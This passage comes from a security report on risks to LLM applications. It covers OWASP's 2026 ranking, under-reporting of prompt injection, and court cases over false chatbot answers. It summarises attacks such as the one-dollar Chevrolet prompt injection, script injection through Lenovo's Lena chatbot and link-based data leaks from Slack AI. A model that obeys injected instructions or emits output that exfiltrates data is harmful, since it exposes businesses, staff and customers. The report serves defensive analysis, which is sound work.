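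| Hidden context exposure | System prompt and other hidden context | 7 | 8 |
| Improper output handling | Outputs | 5 | 10 |

Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. It rose three places, and the results from the vote and the incidents were largely consistent. Theft of computing power falls under unbounded consumption, which rose the most, by four places, and now ranks above system prompt exposure.

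Practitioners voted prompt injection the top LLM risk, but it would have missed OWASP's top ten if the ranking had used incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

Its first place in the final list depends on how OWASP combined the two sources. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, a risk that came first in the vote and eleventh by incidents would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti reports full agreement between vote and data, would score 2 if it came second in both, and would rank first instead. OWASP presumably combined scores rather than ranks, so that a large lead in the vote could make up for a small number of incidents.

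Either way, prompt injection holds its position because of the vote. Voters knew it had ranked first in the previous editions, so the 2026 result is not an independent judgement.

### Why so few injections appear in the incident record

OWASP explains the low count by saying that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect". On this view, a low count reflects how much companies spend on protection and doesn't mean the danger is small.

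The number of recorded incidents is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share of attempts that cause harm, multiplied by the share of harmful cases that somebody records under the right heading. Defence reduces the share of attempts that cause harm, but the count would also be low if there were few attempts or if few harmful cases were recorded correctly, as these invented figures show.

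| Situation | Attempts | Cause harm | Reach the record | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | 10,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 5 |
| Little interest from attackers | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Poor records | 10,000 | 5% | 1% | 5 |

The first two situations involve 10 harmful attacks each, and the third involves 500. Someone who sees only the five recorded incidents can't tell the three apart.

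The newest models resist many injections, with success rates below 1% on Anthropic's fixed list of attacks. But Wilson, of OWASP, told ReversingLabs that injection is unavoidable and that attackers are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. In June, Ariel Fogel, also of OWASP, called injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

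These statements fit the defence explanation if companies mainly limit the damage after a model has been fooled. At the shop, an ownership check on orders would make a successful injection harmless, so nobody would report it. But the survey of website plugins found thousands of sites that had not even secured the conversation history, and strong defence can't explain why those sites are missing from the record.

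Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of personal and confidential data, yet such leaks are common enough to match the vote. OWASP would need to show that defences work much better against injection than against leaks. Logs of blocked attacks from many companies would help show whether attackers often try and fail.

Citadelo, another security firm, takes the low count to mean that attackers are exploiting injection in live systems less and less often. But one year of incident data can't establish a trend, and OWASP has no earlier count to compare it with.

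Incident counts can miss successful injections. An injection can be hard to notice, since an unauthorised refund looks like any other in a shop's records. A company that does notice may prefer to fix the problem without disclosing it.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which the attackers themselves used AI, shows how limited such records can be. By 17 November it contained 289 cases, only 57 of which had reports from two or more independent publishers. According to the site, its figures reflect only what people noticed and wrote up.

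New European rules may improve reporting a little. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn their national response team within 24 hours when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product. Constantin notes that the law governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. It would probably not require the shop to report a customer who talked its assistant into a refund.

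Under-reporting affects every risk, though, so it could explain injection's low rank only if it affected injection more than the others. This is plausible, because a person who finds a stranger's address in a reply may well complain in public, while a successful fraudster keeps quiet.

The honeypot logs give some support to the idea that attackers have little interest in manipulating models, since most of the traffic consisted of attempts to find a working one. This finding applies to exposed model servers, but attackers would also have had little to gain from an injection on many websites, because few of the chatbots that Kaya and colleagues surveyed had tools to misuse.

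Meiri (2026) argues in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* that attackers increasingly map an application's logic, tool schemas and guardrails before attacking it. Meiri writes for Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI and so can watch traffic to real applications. Published counts from that traffic would be much better evidence about the shop's situation than data from decoy model servers.

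An entry in a vulnerability database describes a flaw in software that other people use, whether or not anyone has exploited it. An attack on a company's private application usually leaves no entry, because there is no public product to warn about. For example, the databases list flaws in the WordPress plugin WPBot, but they would not record a successful attack on the shop's own assistant.

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) examined how one such database treats language models. They collected 295 GitHub security advisories, published between January 2025 and January 2026, that mentioned LLM components. They excluded advisories for software with little real connection to LLMs, which left 260, and drew 100 of those at random. Two researchers independently labelled each advisory using OWASP's 2025 categories and settled disagreements by discussion.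 An advisory could have several labels.

| Category | Advisories, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| System prompt leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Prompt injection ranks third in this sample, so vulnerability databases do include at least some cases of it. The sample is much smaller than OWASP's and covers only open-source software, but prompt injection falls outside the top ten in OWASP's, and that gap is large enough to need an explanation.

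Labelling may explain why OWASP's count for prompt injection is low. Ten of the 18 prompt injection advisories also had the label for improper output handling, and ten had the one for excessive agency. Seven had all three labels, so at least 13 of the 18 involved another risk. If the researchers had given each advisory only one label, always choosing the final damage over the entry point, the count for prompt injection would have fallen from 18 to at most 5. OWASP's count would be low for the same reason if its classifiers gave each record a single category. An injection that made an agent misuse a tool would then have counted toward excessive agency, helping to raise its rank.

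Missing detail in advisories could have a similar effect. GitHub's advisories have no field for whether a model was involved. Shifat and colleagues describe a flaw that the database correctly lists as code injection, although an attacker would reach it through prompt templates and model-generated text. They found the model's role by reading the advisory and studying the software. A classifier given only a short description of the faulty code may miss it.

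The labelling and the choice of databases are the best-supported explanations, because another sample from similar records gave a very different result. The other explanations are still possible, and a shop owner can't conclude from OWASP's figures that injections are rare or that existing defences are stopping them.

The count of zero for system prompt leakage is even less informative. A prompt leak from one company's assistant is not normally a defect in a software package, so a database of package defects would rarely include it.

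Misinformation has the opposite pattern. Practitioners voted it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top of OWASP's incident record. Since Shifat and colleagues found no examples in their advisories, most of OWASP's cases probably came from the database of AI harms. A confident wrong answer can cause a loss without any attacker, and the person it misleads has good reason to complain. A test that considers only hostile outsiders would miss many of these failures, even though the shop also wants to protect the correctness of its answers.

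## Cases in which the loss came through the outputs

OWASP's incident data includes many harmful wrong answers, most of which probably involved no attacker. Court rulings and news reports describe a few such cases in more detail. A single case can prove that a loss happened and who paid for it, but not how often such losses happen, because nobody counts the conversations that went well. The cases that reach a court or a newspaper are also the ones in which somebody noticed the mistake, kept a copy and complained.

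### Air Canada's answer about bereavement fares

The best-known ruling is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price and applied for the reduction six days later, and the airline refused.

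The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that the answer was wrong or misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that they had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The fares itemised in the decision differ by C$670.88, so the tribunal seems to have made two small arithmetic errors in the airline's favour.

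Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but gave no reason. The tribunal said this amounted to claiming that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and news reports often present that summary as the airline's own argument. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the website.

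Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff but never submitted them, so the tribunal did not decide whether better-documented terms could have protected it. The airline did not explain what kind of chatbot it was running. Moffatt's conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, and an older system with scripted answers may have produced the mistake. The case is therefore poor evidence about how language models go wrong, though it is still good evidence about who pays for a wrong answer.

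The shop could face the same claim if its assistant told a customer that he could return worn shoes. Each claim would be small, but the assistant might give the same wrong answer to hundreds of people. A customer can trigger the loss by asking a question in good faith, and testers who send only attacks may never ask that question.

### Rulings from 2026

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW had sued over three answers from the company's chatbot. Visitors had asked whether the two doctors who run the company were specialists, and the chatbot said yes each time, giving a different specialist title in each answer. Neither doctor had the training, and two of the three titles do not exist. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000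 for each breach. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not yet final in June, because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

Aesthetify said its contractor had given the chatbot only the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions. Nobody disputed that the website had never called the two doctors specialists, although it did advertise the specialist qualifications of some of their employees. The model may have transferred the title from the employees to the doctors. So a correct returns policy in the shop's document store doesn't guarantee correct answers about returns.

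Air Canada and Aesthetify between them tried most of the obvious defences.

| Argument | Company | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers could find the right information elsewhere on the site | Air Canada | Customers need not check one part of a website against another |
| The chatbot works autonomously | Aesthetify | The company set its limits and could change its answers |
| An outside firm built it | Aesthetify | The company answers for its contractor |
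| Nobody could have foreseen the wrong answer | Aesthetify | Patients obviously want to know about a doctor's qualifications |
| People know that chatbots make mistakes | Aesthetify | Many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer |

After the association's warning letter, Aesthetify had its chatbot switched off, then added an instruction to the prompt and a filter that suppressed the German word for a specialist doctor. The court took the ease of this fix as proof that the company controlled the chatbot, and said it should have taken such precautions before launch.

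*The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, compares the Canadian and German cases and identifies a possible trend towards strict liability, meaning liability without fault. That goes a little further than the rulings. The Canadian tribunal found negligence, though it required little proof, and the German court mainly ordered a company to stop making false statements, a milder remedy than damages.

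A third ruling protects people who never used the tool. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. The overviews had described a publishing house as running subscription scams, and the court granted the publisher an interim injunction (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not claim the legal protection that search engines and hosts have for other people's material. Google had argued that its warning to double-check AI answers was enough, and it plans to appeal (Boyd, 2026, *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*).

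A warning or a set of terms is an especially weak defence against someone in the publisher's position, who has never seen the chat window or agreed to anything. In the shop's case, this could be a shoe manufacturer whose products the assistant wrongly describes as unsafe.

DLA Piper knew of no comparable American decision in June 2026. In July a court refused to dismiss the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit over Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The court has not found Google liable. California's law AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that the other side was partly to blame.

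### The one-dollar Chevrolet

The Hamm court left open whether a company is also responsible when a user provokes the false answer with leading questions, as the hostile customer does.

In December 2023, Chevrolet of Watsonville, a car dealership in California, had a sales chatbot that ran on ChatGPT. Futurism reports that a programmer got it to write code and that other visitors joined in once the screenshots spread. One of them, Chris Bakke, got it to agree to sell him a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for a dollar and to call the offer legally binding. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Bakke had first given the chatbot new instructions, so this was a direct prompt injection through an ordinary chat window.

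The dealership did not lose a car. Gizmodo reports that the chatbot did nothing irreversible, and Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note that the vendor, Fullpath, took it offline. The head of Fullpath said that the logs showed people trying for hours, that the chatbot had resisted many attempts, and that it had never disclosed confidential dealership data. In all the cases, these remarks are the closest thing to a record of how many attempts were made, but they come from the company that sold the product and include no counts.

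Moffatt won because the chatbot's answer was believable and Moffatt had believed it. Bakke could hardly have claimed to believe an offer of a new car for a dollar, especially after telling the chatbot how to behave. *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article on American agency law, analyzes such promises through apparent authority, which depends on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do, whatever its instructions allowed. A company logo and an official customer-service role may lead a reasonable customer to trust a promise. Under that test, a plausible discount carries more legal risk for a business than an absurd one.

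In 2026, BMW Toronto's chatbot made a customer a plausible offer of C$27,162.79 for a used car that needed major repairs. The customer asked for more, and a salesperson then withdrew the offer, calling it an AI error, and proposed C$20,000. The dealers' association UCDA thought no enforceable contract existed, because the customer had made a counteroffer instead of accepting the first price. The dealership honoured the original figure anyway after the broadcaster CBC contacted it, according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*. It therefore agreed to pay about C$7,000 more than its corrected price. No attacker or court was involved, and if UCDA is right the dealership had no legal duty to pay, so the cost of a mistaken output can depend on who hears about it.

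If a customer shows the shop a screenshot of a promised refund, the shop needs to know which messages led to the promise. Moffatt's screenshot was honest, but a hostile customer could leave those messages out. The shop's own copy of the conversation would show them, but the shop may have no reliable copy if its plugin keeps the history only in the visitor's browser.

### Output that another program runs

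All these answers did harm only because a person read them. If a program instead reads a model's output and treats part of it as an instruction, a prompt injection becomes an ordinary software attack.

| Where the output goes | What can happen if nothing checks it | Usual defence |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | A script in the output runs with the access of whoever is viewing the page | Encode the output so that the browser displays code as text |
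| Database | Text that becomes part of a query changes what the query does | Parameterised queries and an account with few permissions |
| Terminal | The computer runs the text as a command | A short list of permitted commands, or an isolated machine |

Developers who display a model's output as web code do so partly because the output seems to come from their own system. They would not do this with a stranger's message, but the model's reply may contain whatever the stranger asked for. Checking only the incoming message is not enough, since the model can change the text before it reaches the page.

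Developers can solve this problem more fully than prompt injection, because a database that receives the model's output still separates commands from values, and a browser can still treat text and code differently if the developer marks the text properly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises developers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions and to restrict what the model's outputs can reach.

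In August 2025 researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, disclosed a flaw of this kind in Lena, the support chatbot on Lenovo's website. They got Lena to include web code in a reply, and Lenovo's software stored and displayed the reply without making the code harmless. If the customer then asked for a human, the code could run in the support agent's browser and send the agent's session cookie, the token that keeps a user logged in, to an outsider, who might have been able to use it to enter the support system as the agent. Lenovo fixed the flaw after Cybernews reported it. A better-behaved model would have made the attack harder but would not have removed the flaw, which was in how the website handled the chatbot's output.

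The dispute over Eurostar's chatbot centered on the objection that a script in the attacker's own browser harms nobody else. In the Lena case, a second person opened the same conversation. A tester at the shop should therefore find out where else each reply appears, such as on the screen staff use to take over a chat or in a weekly report to managers. Black-box access may not reveal this, because customers can't see internal screens or reports.

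Output can also leak data without running any code. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues list a 2024 case in which a message planted in a public channel made Slack AI, the assistant in the workplace chat service Slack, produce a link that leaked information from the victim's private channels. Encoding the output would not have stopped this, since a link is legitimate output. An application can instead refuse to display links to addresses that its owner hasn't approved.

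### Collecting answers to train a rival

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when a competitor distills their models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

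| Developer | Exchanges | What the questions were about |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

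None of this required a jailbreak or an injection. Anthropic gives an example prompt, an ordinary request for careful data analysis, and says it may look harmless on its own. The campaigns were revealed by similar requests repeated across many accounts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A guardrail that checks one message at a time would have no basis for blocking the individual prompts. Attack success rate doesn't help either, because every useful answer is a success for the collector and also looks like good service.

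Limits on each account don't help much either. OWASP lists model cloning among the dangers of unbounded consumption and recommends a quota for each source of requests, but 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is only about 670 per account. Anthropic describes one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixed the collectors' traffic with other customers' traffic, and replaced accounts as they were banned.

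Buying the answers can cost much less than developing a model. At the 2.8 cents calculated earlier for a short exchange with Claude Fable 5.2, 16 million exchanges would cost about $450,000. The actual cost could have been several times higher because coding tasks produce long answers. The campaigns also used earlier models at other prices.

Anthropic has a stake in this dispute because it competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns in arguing for American limits on chip exports to China. It is well placed to count the exchanges, since they passed through its own systems. But outsiders can't check the evidence it used to identify the culprits, which consists of network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Anthropic also asserts, without having measured it, that the collected answers account for a significant part of the Chinese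 developers' progress.

Anthropic calls the technique itself legitimate and widely used, but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions. So the dispute is largely about whether a company that sells answers may decide who buys them and how buyers use them.

The shop has much less to fear. A collector wants the general ability of the model behind the assistant, and can get that directly from the provider, without a system prompt that keeps steering the conversation to shoes. Collecting through the shop's chat window would also be very slow, since 16 million exchanges at one message a minute would take 30 years. The shop has added mainly a returns policy and some instructions on tone, which are either already public or worth little to anyone who trains models.

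The risk is greater for a company whose product is its answers. For example, a rival might learn more from a large collection of OpenEvidence's medical answers than from the system prompt OpenEvidence sued over. Such a company needs to watch for bulk collection even if its assistant has passed every test for prompt injection.
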